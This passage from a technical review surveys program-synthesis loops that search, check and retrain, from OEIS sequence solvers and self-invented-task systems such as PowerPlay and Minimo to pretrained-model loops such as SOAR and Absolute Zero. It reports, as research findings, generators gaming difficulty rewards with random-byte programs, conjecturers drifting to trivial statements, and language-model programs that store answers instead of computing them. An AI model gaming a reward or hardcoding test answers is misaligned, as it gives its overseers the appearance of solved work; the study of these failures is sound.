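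The two collections also use different tests. LODA lowered its default number of terms to eight, which brought in 10,000 more sequences but made coincidental matches more likely. Strandgaard warned that a program for a sequence with fewer than 40 listed terms may well be wrong beyond those terms. For some sequences, however, LODA checks up to 100,000 terms, far more than the OEIS loop does. Since late 2025, LODA has also been able to export formulas to Lean, where someone could try to prove them correct.

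### Training once on synthetic sequences

d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, trained a network without using the encyclopedia at all. They generated random formulas with one to ten operators, such as addition, multiplication and remainder. Each formula computes the next term from constants, the term's position and up to six earlier terms. They chose random starting values between −10 and 10, computed the sequence, and trained a transformer to recover the formula from the terms.

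Training took at least 250 rounds of 5 million formulas each. A round took about an hour on 16 graphics processors, so the total was at least 4,000 processor-hours. The extended run in *Alien Coding* took three months on a server with four older graphics processors, or at most about 8,600 processor-hours.

D'Ascoli and colleagues tested the network on the first 10,000 OEIS sequences labelled "easy", meaning that there is a clear way to find further terms. The network took the first 25 terms of each sequence and proposed ten formulas by beam search. The system then chose the formula that best fitted those terms and used it to predict the next ten. It was right for 21.3 percent of the sequences. One formula it found, for the last two digits of the powers of two, doubles the previous term and keeps the remainder after division by 100.

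On new synthetic sequences with up to ten operators, the network was right 78.4 percent of the time. One reason for the drop is that the language can't express some of the easy sequences, such as the primes. Random formulas also produce a different mix of sequences from those people consider worth recording. Such differences affected the network even on synthetic data, where its accuracy fell by more than half when the starting values lay outside the usual range.

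A built-in function of the mathematics software Mathematica, which only looks for linear recurrences, reached 19.5 percent on the same test without any training. With 15 terms instead of 25, the network led by more, 19.2 to 14.8 percent. A second network, which predicted the next terms directly, beat both with 29.5 percent for 25 terms, but it produced no program to check or reuse.

### A small test of retraining

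Butt, Wiggers and colleagues (2022), in *Program synthesis for integer sequence generation*, combined synthetic data with a search, check and retrain loop. They started with a small network already trained on code and trained it further on about 10,000 random programs in a LISP-like language, which took 20 hours on one graphics processor. In each of 20 iterations, the network proposed ten programs for each of 10,000 easy OEIS sequences and then trained on programs from the search.

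They also ran versions with one part changed.

| Version | Sequences solved after 20 iterations |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 11.5% |
| Found programs chosen uniformly for training, without favoring recent and accurate ones | 10.4% |
| 10,000 new random programs per iteration instead of found ones | 8.7% |
| No hindsight relabelling | 5.3% |

The 8.7 percent version is the closest so far to a direct control for retraining on found programs. It used the same network, language and targets, and also trained throughout. The version retrained on found programs solved about 280 more sequences, or roughly a third more.

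The last row directly tests hindsight relabelling, which Gauthier and Urban's runs did not. Without relabelling, the loop solved fewer than half as many sequences, and fewer than the version trained only on random programs. Part of this drop may come from how solutions were counted, if the loop without relabelling got no credit for solving sequences other than its targets.

Butt and colleagues also tested a version in which they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones before the synthetic training. The training programs were random too, so this loop started from scratch. The pretrained network gave only "some improvement" over this version.

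A sequence counted as solved if a program produced terms 26 to 35 correctly. The full loop also used these terms to decide which programs to train on, while the control had no access to them. This is an important weakness, because the experiment shows that retraining helps to solve a given set of targets but doesn't test whether the network improves on new sequences. Butt and colleagues call the results preliminary and report a single percentage for each version, so it is unclear how much of the difference could be chance.

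### Programs written from descriptions

Language models usually work from a description of these sequences rather than from their terms. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024), the model receives an entry's name and comments but not its terms, and has to write a Python program that computes the terms within a time limit, without simply storing them.

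The benchmark has 1,000 sequences. Half are among the oldest in the encyclopedia and half are recent additions, which are unlikely to be in the older models' training data. The table shows the share of recent sequences for which a model's program got every tested term right within four seconds.

| Model | 250 easy sequences | 250 hard sequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 1.2% |
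| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56.8% | 4.4% |
| o3 | 68.4% | 4.4% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. Some of the hard sequences also have no known efficient program, so even a perfect programmer would fail on part of the set.

Another language model checked the programs for stored answers and agreed with a human 95 percent of the time. It flagged 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs for the hard sequences and none of GPT-5's. The OEIS loop needs such a check less because its language has no lists and it favours small programs, which discourages storing terms.

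A program written from a description is less likely to match the terms by coincidence, because the search didn't select it for matching them. But a description supplies much of the information that the OEIS loop has to guess. For example, the word "primes" in a sequence's name indicates which concept the program should use.

*OEIS-Equiv* (2026) pairs 200 programs in Gauthier and Urban's language with programs that the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote for the same sequences. A Lean proof confirms that the two programs in each pair agree on all inputs. Models tested on the benchmark must find such proofs themselves. No model proved more than three equivalences, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself proved none. The 200 pairs are a selection, so they don't show how often a language model can solve an OEIS sequence.

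### Why the totals don't give a ranking

| | *Alien Coding*, extended run | LODA | d'Ascoli and colleagues | Butt and colleagues | O'Malley and colleagues, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 351,663 | most of the encyclopedia, now over 390,000 entries | 10,000 easy | 10,000 easy | 250 easy and 250 hard, all recent |
| Solved | 78,118 | over 150,000 | about 2,130 | about 1,150 | 171 easy, 11 hard |
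| Language | 14 symbols | over 30 operations, plus calls to other solutions | recurrence formulas with 9 operators | LISP-like, 18 functions | Python |
| Human input besides the language | no programs | some handwritten programs | design of the formula generator | network trained on human code | human text and code, plus the entry's description |
| Computing | 3 months on 4 graphics processors | volunteers' computers, total unknown | at least 4,000 graphics processor-hours | 20 hours on one graphics processor, plus 20 iterations | model's training unknown |
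| Test | all listed terms | at least 8 terms by default, up to 100,000 for some | terms 26 to 35, unseen | terms 26 to 35, also used to guide training | tested terms, within 4 seconds |

The extended run solved 22.2 percent of its targets, and d'Ascoli and colleagues solved 21.3 percent of theirs. This similarity means very little. The extended run attempted the whole encyclopedia, including sequences that no short program can compute. But it benefited from hindsight relabelling and proposed more than 80,000 programs per sequence over its 190 iterations, while d'Ascoli and colleagues' network proposed ten.

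Comparing the methods on the same targets would take little work and would remove one of these differences, though the differences in language and computing would remain. LODA's programs and many of Gauthier and Urban's are public, so someone could count how many of the 10,000 easy sequences each collection covers and test all the programs on the same further terms.

### An experiment that would settle it

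To measure the value of retraining, researchers would need to compare several methods using the same language, targets, checker and total computing time, including training time. Five versions would cover the main alternatives.

| Version | Source of new programs |
|---|---|
| Random | random generation throughout |
| Mutation | random changes to stored solutions, as in LODA |
| Trained once | a network trained on random programs and their outputs, then left unchanged |
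| Fresh data | a network that keeps training, but only on new random programs |
| Full loop | a network retrained on stored solutions |

All five should get credit for accidental solutions, since otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of retraining with that of hindsight relabelling. The checker should use only the listed terms, and the researchers should save the further terms for a final count of the programs that also match them.

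They should also set aside whole families of sequences until the end, to test whether the network has learned anything that carries over to new targets. Solving the entry for the number of ways to choose 47 things hardly tests this if the system has trained on the entries for 46 and 48.

Gauthier and Urban's 2022 run took less than 100 CPU days. Five runs of each version at that scale would take at most 2,500 CPU days, or about 39 days on a 64-core machine. Their three identical short runs ended within 4 percent of one another, so five runs per version should be enough to detect a difference much smaller than the one-third gain Butt and colleagues found.

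The researchers would also need to compare the versions at several points during the runs. If the full loop took an early lead over the mutation version that then stayed the same, most of the benefit would come from the first few rounds of training. A lead that kept growing with computing time would be much stronger evidence that each round of retraining makes the next one more productive.

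## Random-start systems that invent their own tasks

A loop with a fixed list of tasks can run out of tasks at the right difficulty to learn from. A system that also generates its own tasks could keep making suitable ones.

The model of stalling gives a rough idea of which tasks are suitable. Suppose the system attempts a task 1,000 times and finds the solution with probability p on each attempt. Training on the solution can raise its log-probability by at most −log p, because log p can't rise above log 1 = 0. Multiplying this by the chance of finding the solution in at least one of the 1,000 attempts gives the most the system can learn from the task on average.

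| p | Chance of finding the solution | Largest possible gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | nearly 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 100 | nearly 100% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 300 | 96% | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 11.5 | 0.1 |

In this model, the best tasks are ones the system solves a few times in 1,000 attempts. Training makes their solutions more likely, so they soon stop being useful and the system has to keep producing harder ones.

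### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a general method for a system to invent its own tasks. PowerPlay searches for a new task paired with a change to the current problem solver. It accepts the first pair that meets three conditions: the old solver can't solve the new task, the changed solver can, and the changed solver still solves every earlier task. The search then starts again from the changed solver. One reason to let the system choose its tasks, given in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012), is that human teachers generally don't know which tasks the solver can't solve yet.

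There are far more pairs of tasks and solvers than solvers alone, but the search may still be faster because the system can often choose a simple task with an easy solution. One version orders the candidates by universal search. Each candidate has to invent the task, change the solver and show that the three conditions hold, all within its share of the time. Re-testing old tasks takes some of that time, so the search favors changes that affect few earlier skills. A new task can also be to solve an old one with less time or memory.

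The system could keep inventing trivial tasks forever, for example by memorising one new answer after another in unused parts of its memory. Schmidhuber expected limited storage and the ease of reusing existing code to stop this. He acknowledged that always taking the easiest new task can mean missing large long-term gains, and that self-made tasks can slow the search for a solution to a user's task. He also advised against letting a general version run uncontrolled on the internet, because the tasks it chose might conflict with what people want.

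Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tried the method on a small network that moved a viewing window over a photograph of Lugano. For each task, the network received a set of input numbers and had to stop in a particular internal state. In one run it learned 340 tasks, of which 67 were new skills and 273 simplified the network. On average, a new skill changed only 2.9 of the 1,120 connections, which fits the prediction that the search favors small changes.

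The number of new skills is weak evidence of useful ability, though, because a new task was in effect any input on which the network had previously failed to stop in time, and the goal was whatever state it later stopped in. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether these skills helped with tasks from outside the system.

### Minimo

Mathematics is a more natural source of self-made tasks, because a proof checker can confirm that the system has solved them. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) present Minimo, a system that starts from a random network and the axioms of one mathematical domain. It proposes statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. They tested it on propositional logic, the arithmetic of whole numbers, and commutative groups (an abstract version of addition with an identity element and inverses).

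Minimo uses a single network with about 8 million weights to generate conjectures and guide the search for proofs. A randomly initialized network would almost never generate a well-formed statement, so at each step Minimo allows only symbols that can lead to one. The resulting conjectures are always well-formed but may be false, and Minimo proved only 10 to 20 percent of those in its early batches. It looks for proofs with an AlphaZero-style tree search of up to 1,000 expansions.

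Minimo measures how hard a statement is by the probability of its proof under the current policy. In each round, it labels the least probable tenth of the proofs "hard", the most probable half "trivial" and the rest "easy". The network learns to write statements for a given label, and Minimo then prompts it for hard ones. As the policy improves, proofs that used to be hard become more probable, so a statement needs a less obvious proof to be labeled hard.

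Failed searches also supply training data. Suppose Minimo conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. It can't prove this, but while applying the axioms it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Hindsight relabelling turns those steps into a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which then serves as an example of a true conjecture with a measurable difficulty. A single search can yield hundreds of such statements. Minimo removes steps that the new proof doesn't need. It also skips statements it has seen before, to avoid training repeatedly on facts like 0 = 0.

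Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo for five rounds of 200 conjectures in each domain, with three random seeds. The proofs it found for its own conjectures became longer.

| Domain | Average steps, first round | Average steps, end of run | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

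The success rate is a poor measure of progress for a system that sets its own problems. When Poesia and colleagues turned off relabelling in arithmetic, the share of proved conjectures rose sharply because most conjectures had become trivial, often with the conclusion 0 = 0 and a few unnecessary assumptions. A better test is to compare earlier and later policies on the same conjectures. In the runs with relabelling, later policies generally gave higher probabilities to the proofs of new conjectures than earlier policies did, although the gains shrank in the final rounds.

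Minimo was also tested on 30 theorems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and 10 from the Natural Number Game, an online introduction to formal proof. It proved more from each set as it trained on its own conjectures. Only the final arithmetic network proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m. Its induction step took 12 lines, compared with 7 in a human proof. The test is small, but it provides evidence that practice on self-made tasks helped with outside ones, which the PowerPlay experiments did not.

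Minimo's hardest conjectures were mostly long rather than deep. In the last round on groups, the statement with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Since e is the identity element, both sides equal e under the assumption. Minimo can't store a theorem and use it in later proofs, and proofs without such lemmas can be exponentially longer, so it has little opportunity to build deeper results on earlier ones.

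### Theorems as new moves

To address this, *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (2025) added a measure of usefulness to Minimo's loop. The measure is based on whether later proofs can reuse a theorem and whether the theorem makes those proofs more likely.

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a system that makes reuse part of its search. The system works in propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". It writes proofs on a stack, much as Gauthier and Urban's system writes programs. Three of its four symbols add an axiom to the stack, and the fourth applies the rule. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, that formula is a theorem. The system then adds it to its list of future goals and trains on the steps that led to it.

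Each proof attempt has at most seven steps, and even "A implies A" takes five. The system gets around this limit by turning theorems into new symbols, so that a single step can stand for a whole earlier proof. It added 38 such symbols over six generations, choosing the most general theorems that it proved least reliably when it tried them again. *Alien Coding* did nearly the opposite, choosing the most frequent sequences of symbols as its global macros. Those save less work than theorems that are hard to prove again, because the network can already write them.

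The system found tens of thousands of theorems, which covered 9 of the 30 problems from Kleene's textbook. Ota and colleagues also gave the stored theorems as lemmas to several language models that had no part in finding them, and most of the models then proved more of the textbook problems.

### Why difficulty is a poor reward

Minimo can target difficult statements fairly safely because it labels a statement "hard" only if it has proved it. Without a proof check, rewarding difficulty fails completely. Minimo still drifted towards long-winded statements, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collapse in pretrained systems.

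Cowsik and colleagues built a self-play system in which a generator writes programs and a learner predicts their output. They at first considered rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict, but it could earn that reward by writing programs that print random bytes. In their language, which can read random input, the five-symbol program `+[,.]` does this by reading a random byte, printing it and repeating until the byte is 0. No learner can do better than 8 bits per byte on random bytes, because all 256 values are equally likely, so the output would always stay hard to predict and teach the learner nothing.

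A learning-progress reward avoids this problem by measuring how much the learner's error falls instead of the error itself. Schmidhuber used this idea in earlier work on artificial curiosity, where an agent is rewarded for getting better at predicting what it observes. The reward is zero for random bytes, because the learner's error on them never falls, and for output the learner already predicts perfectly, because there is no error left to reduce.

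### The reward formula

Cowsik and colleagues estimate progress from the learner's weights. In round e, a program's reward is

r = | Σⱼ gⱼ × Pⱼ × (aⱼ − bⱼ) |,

where the sum runs over all the weights. The current value of weight j is bⱼ, and aⱼ is its value halfway through the run so far, in round e/2. The gradient gⱼ is the rate at which the learner's loss on the program's output changes as that weight increases. The factor Pⱼ comes from the learner's optimiser and is larger for weights whose gradients have usually been small.

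Without P and the absolute value, the sum would be a standard first-order estimate of the loss at the old weights minus the loss at the current ones. That difference measures how much the learner has improved since the halfway point on this output, which it may never have seen before. A program therefore gets a high reward if its output depends on what the learner has recently been learning.

Suppose a learner has only two weights and P is 1. Since the halfway point, the first weight has risen by 0.3 and the second hasn't changed, so a − b is −0.3 for the first and 0 for the second.

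| Output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random bytes | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Partly learned pattern | (−1, 0.5) | 0.3 |

The random bytes have the largest gradient, but it points in a direction where the learner has made no lasting progress. In a real network, the gradients from random bytes would not be exactly perpendicular to the learner's path, but they should mostly cancel out over many rounds. This is one reason to look back over half the run instead of a single round.

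In each round, the learner trains on the output of new programs, of slightly altered versions of earlier successful ones, and of replayed old programs. The generator learns by policy gradient and by imitating programs in proportion to their rewards. A penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from uniform random choice.

Programs here have no target to meet, and the system keeps them only for what the learner can learn from them. In the OEIS loop, a solution stays in the table until a smaller or faster one replaces it. Cowsik and colleagues' system instead cuts each archived program's stored reward by 3 percent per round, which halves it in about 23 rounds, so a program that was useful early on soon loses its place to newer ones.

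### What the reward contributes

Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several at small scale. They then compared it with some alternatives, using 1-million-parameter learners. The table shows the learners' loss in bits per byte on natural data they had never trained on. Lower is better, and uniform guessing would score 8.

| Version | Web text | Music | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
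| Full system | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| Without the absolute value | 5.06 | 2.21 | 6.14 |
| Rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| Looking back one round instead of half the run | 6.39 | 3.35 | 7.22 |
| Actual drop in loss after an update | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| Random programs, no generator | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |
| Reward reversed | 10.62 | 11.00 | 10.59 |

Rewarding the drop in loss after an update, a direct measure of progress, did much worse than the formula. Some runs with this reward or the one-round version collapsed while others did reasonably well, so the averages for both partly reflect failed runs.

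In the shuffled version, the generator received rewards that belonged to other programs, so it couldn't learn which programs were useful. It still achieved about three quarters of the full system's improvement over random programs on text and music, and a little over a third on images. Other parts of the system, such as replaying and altering old programs, must therefore account for much of the gain. Matching rewards to the right programs helps, but less than comparing the full system with random programs would suggest.

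### Sequences the generator found

The generator came to write programs that print several familiar number sequences. One is `+[.L>]`, which prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, with values wrapping around at 256. It sets the first memory cell to 1, then repeatedly prints the current cell, applies `L` and moves to the next cell. `L` is a built-in shortcut that clears the current cell and adds three times its value to the next one.

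| Family | Earliest saved round in self-play | Expected first round with random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0 | about 105 |
| Geometric | 256 | more than 53,000 |
| Fibonacci | 512 | more than 53,000 |

The language has 18 instructions and an end marker. If all 19 symbols are equally likely, a random program has a 1 in 894 million chance of being exactly `+[.L>]`. At 1,024 programs a round, this program would appear about once every 870,000 rounds on average. Other programs also print geometric sequences, so such programs are probably less rare as a group.

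The bound of 53,000 rounds is based on neither family appearing in the random sample. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. With n = 164 million, each family's probability is below about 1 in 55 million.

They saved the generator's programs only every 256 rounds, so the sequences may have appeared earlier than the table shows. But they also searched the programs from all their scaling experiments, which gave self-play several chances to find each family early. The difference is far too large for a few extra runs to explain.

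### Power laws on natural data

The main test was whether more self-play improves the learner's predictions of natural data. For each kind of data, Cowsik and colleagues took the best results at each level of computation C and fitted the curve

L = E + A × C^(−α).

Here L is the loss, E is the level at which it would eventually flatten out, and the exponent α determines how quickly the gap between them closes. Halving that gap takes about 280 times as much computation with α = 0.123, the value for web text, and about 14 times as much with α = 0.260, the value for 8-bit audio.

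| Data | Exponent from self-play | Published exponents from training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Images | 0.066 or 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The learner's predictions can differ from those of a model trained on the data even when their exponents are similar. The learner has no access to facts about the world, such as the spelling of English words, so its loss should flatten out at a higher level. The exponents are also sensitive to details such as the order of the color values in images, which gave two different exponents for the same pictures.

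Cowsik and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing facts about one kind of data from general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, that occur in many kinds. Self-play can teach only the general patterns. Besides the control that used random programs, they ran a second control in which learners trained on text from random grammars, a hand-designed source of nested structure. On natural text and code, these learners did better than the self-play learners, but they did worse on images, music, audio and speech.

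The research team tuned the learning rates, the batch size and the penalty on the generator to reduce the loss on two kinds of natural data, web text and DNA. The results for these two are therefore less clean than those for images, audio and music. This tuning can't easily explain the advantage over random programs, since the team tuned the random-program baseline on the same data.

### Learning from examples

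A second group of tests measured whether the learner could pick up a rule from examples in its input without further training. In the addition task, for instance, the input 0, 17, 25, 42 means that 17 + 25 = 42, with 0 marking the start of an example. After several such examples, the learner sees two new numbers and has to predict their sum.

At first the learner predicted common bytes or copied earlier ones. After about four examples it started to get the lower four of the sum's eight binary digits right, and by eight examples it was getting the upper four right too. It also reached almost 100 percent accuracy on reversing a string, looking up values in a list of pairs, and keeping track of a stack. It improved with more examples at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on random grammars did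 well only at looking up values.

Self-play also reduced the data needed for ordinary training. A network starting from the self-play weights needed 320 million bytes of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one starting from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end, the difference in loss had become much smaller, and the comparison doesn't count the computation spent on self-play.

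All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and could read at most 4,096 bytes at a time. Nobody knows yet whether the power laws continue for larger models.

The experiments also don't show whether such a system would help with program synthesis. The generator doesn't take a target as input, so a user can't ask it for a program that lists the primes. But its programs and their outputs could replace the random formulas that d'Ascoli and colleagues used to train their synthesis network. A simple test of the value of self-made tasks would be to train that network on the new data and see whether it solves more of the encyclopedia's sequences.

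## The same loop begun from a pretrained language model

A pretrained model can usually write a factorial program on its first attempt, because it learned from human code that contains many examples, whereas the random policy in the OEIS loop needs almost 200,000 attempts on average. A loop that starts from a pretrained model therefore has plenty of successes to train on in its first iteration, and it can work in ordinary languages such as Python and Rust. The strongest program-writing systems of late 2026 all start from pretrained models.

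The drawback of starting from a pretrained model is that its successes are harder to interpret. When Gauthier and Urban's system produced a test for primes, the loop must have found it, because the network had not been trained on one. A pretrained model may have reproduced its solution from human code or worked it out, and the program can look the same either way. This is a bigger problem with public test sets, because their solutions may be in the training text.

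### From ARC puzzles to Python programs

The idea is several years old. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) names a 2022 system by Haluptzok and colleagues as the closest earlier design. A language model wrote programming problems with solutions, an interpreter filtered out the wrong solutions, and the model trained on the rest. *CodeIt* (2024) applied a search, check and retrain loop to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. *CodeIt* solved 59 of 400 evaluation puzzles in a small language designed for ARC. Hindsight relabelling improved its results by 40 percent, and in later iterations it found shorter programs for 53 percent of the puzzles it had solved.

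Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, replaced the special language with Python. Their system, SOAR, makes 6,000 attempts per puzzle, half of them new programs and half revisions of earlier programs based on what those got wrong. The checker runs each program on the example grids. SOAR then chooses the answer for the new grid by a vote among the programs' outputs, giving more weight to programs that got more examples right.

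After each search, SOAR retrains the original model on a selection of the programs. Hindsight relabelling can use every attempt, but it helped less than in CodeIt. Before retraining, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 29.3 percent of the 400 training puzzles with 3,000 attempts per puzzle. Training only on correct programs raised this to 34.7 percent, and the best mixture of relabelled programs raised it to 36.5 percent. Relabelled programs chosen at random raised it only to 32.4 percent. Relabelling probably helped less here than in CodeIt because a model that already solves many puzzles depends less on its failed attempts for training examples.

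Pourcel and colleagues ran four iterations on the training puzzles and then two on the 400 test puzzles, without access to the test answers. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Model size | Search without training | Trained on its own programs | Trained on all five models' programs | After two iterations on test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
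| 14 billion | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| 32 billion | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| 72 billion | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| 123 billion | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

For four of the five models, the largest improvement came from adding the other models' programs. The shared collection also covered more iterations, but much of the improvement probably came from the models learning from one another. A combined vote of all five models solved 52 percent.

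The gains shrank over the iterations. Pourcel and colleagues suspect a lack of variety is one cause, since the programs for solved puzzles grew more alike. For unsolved puzzles, variety fell after the first iteration and then held steady.

### Self-made tasks and a 200-iteration run

A pretrained model can also work without a fixed list of targets, like the systems that invent their own tasks from a random start. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets and solves the tasks. It proposes a small Python program and an input, and Python runs the program twice to get the output and confirm that it doesn't vary.

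The model then has to work out a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write the program from a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs. In the last case, Python also tests the program on the other half.

Reinforcement learning trains the model as both proposer and solver. The proposer's reward for a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved in one of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875. Tasks that the solver always or never solves give no reward. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input, and they say the model could have started without it. The title's "zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning stage, since the model had already learned from human text and code.

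The average score on code and mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 40.7 percent for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 percent for one with 7 billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 percent for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off at about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on Python tasks, yet it gained more in mathematics (15.2 points) than in code (5.0 points). It is unlikely to have learned much algebra from tracing small programs, so part of the mathematics gain may come from better use of what it had learned in pretraining.

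A system rewarded only for difficulty may invent tasks that are hard but useless, a risk also seen with random starts. *GASP* (2026) makes this objection to self-play without goals and uses difficult real problems to guide the tasks the system invents. Bailey and colleagues tested a similar remedy over 200 iterations, on mathematical proofs in Lean instead of programs.

One such loop starts with 3,323 problems and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write proofs. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model, the conjecturer, generates an easier related problem. Another copy, the solver, attempts each original and generated problem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. A third copy, the guide, scores how relevant and how clearly stated each generated problem is. The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score times a difficulty score, which is zero for problems that are unsolved or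 among the easiest. Training updates the solver and the conjecturer but not the guide.

Without the guide, the conjecturer drifted towards long statements of the form "A or B or C". These made up more than 80 percent of its problems late in the run, compared with less than 10 percent of the original problems. The solver could prove many of them, which gave it more training data than in the run with the guide, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

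To estimate where the runs would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R is the share of problems solved so far, and R₀ is its starting value. C is the number of generated outputs, and A is the ceiling. M is the value of C at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how sharply the curve bends. The fitted ceiling was 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. Refitting on half the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 points, so the guide's benefit is small and somewhat uncertain. The full system's ceiling was 7 percent above that of reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. Because the formula always levels off, the fit assumes a plateau and can only estimate its height.

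### Verifiers instead of test cases

The programs in SOAR and *Absolute Zero* have to pass only a finite number of tests, the same weakness as in the OEIS checker. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tests with Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. Verus accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its specification for every possible input. A specification for sorting, for example, can require the output to be in order.

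A 3-billion-parameter model, the solver, attempts each specification ten times. Each specification is labelled from "easy" to "impossible" according to the solver's success rate. A proposer is then prompted with labelled examples to write new specifications at a chosen level of difficulty. Each iteration retrains the solver from its original weights on at most one proved solution per specification. The loop does not train the proposer, which changes only through the examples in its prompt.

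On 274 specifications translated from another language, a prompting method without training solved 24.1 percent on an average attempt. A loop that trained only on solutions to these specifications reached 34.5 percent, and the full loop, which also used invented specifications, reached 65.6 percent. When Wilf and colleagues trained on all solutions without checking them, the result fell to 31.8 percent, so the invented specifications gave no benefit without the checker.

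The results kept improving with more specifications, but each further gain took a larger increase in their number. Going from 4,000 to 32,000 new specifications per iteration raised the share from 59.5 to 74.3 percent.

In *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the specifications as well as the programs, in Verus and two similar languages, Dafny and Frama-C. Such a loop could satisfy the verifier with trivial programs, so it also selects for rarity. If a share P of the programs has a feature, that feature's surprisal is −log₂ P. When 10 percent of programs have loops, a program with a loop scores 3.3 bits and one without scores 0.15. The average over the collection is its entropy, which is 0.47 bits here and would be 1 bit if half the programs had loops. Poesia and colleagues rank the successful examples on four features, including loop structure and proof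 length, and train on the one-third that ranks highest on any of them.

Claude models made the first 10,000 attempts for each language, and an open model with 32 billion parameters trained on the successes. The open model then ran the loop for five iterations in Dafny and Verus and two in Frama-C, with up to 30,000 attempts per iteration. By the fifth iteration, it matched or beat Claude's success rates at starting, repairing and extending programs. Variety was mostly still increasing after five iterations.

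The Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco*, a November 2026 blog post, describes the resulting collection of more than 100,000 programs as grown "from scratch". This is a looser sense of the term than in the OEIS work, because the system drew on Claude's programs, language manuals and descriptions of projects on GitHub. When Claude wrote programs without the project descriptions, the number of different subject words in 128 programs fell from 555 to 151, and the model kept returning to textbook topics such as stacks and search trees.

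### A control with the same amount of data

A model may improve over the loop only because each iteration adds training data. To show that the recursion itself helps, a study has to compare the result with a model trained on the same amount of data generated by the original model.

Wilf and colleagues came close to this by fixing the total number of new specifications. The solver reached 21.0 percent with 1,000 specifications in a single batch and 42.3 percent with five iterations of 200. But every iteration revisits the whole collection, so the five-iteration version also made more attempts and did more training.

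Schröder ran a stricter control on a different task, predicting what a Lua program prints. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs and predicted each one's output four times, without writing reasoning. If at least one prediction was wrong, the program joined the training set with the interpreter's output as the correct answer. The filter also lets through some programs that the model mostly gets right. If the model predicts a program's output correctly 90 percent of the time, the program still has a 34 percent chance of joining, since 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

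The loop ran for three iterations, which added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs. Each iteration trained the original model again on everything collected so far, and the newly trained model generated the next batch. In the control, the original model generated all the programs. Schröder ran four copies of each version and tested them on 2,340 new programs.

| Training programs | Loop | Control |
|---|---|---|
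| None | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | not tested |
| 900 | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 14.6% |

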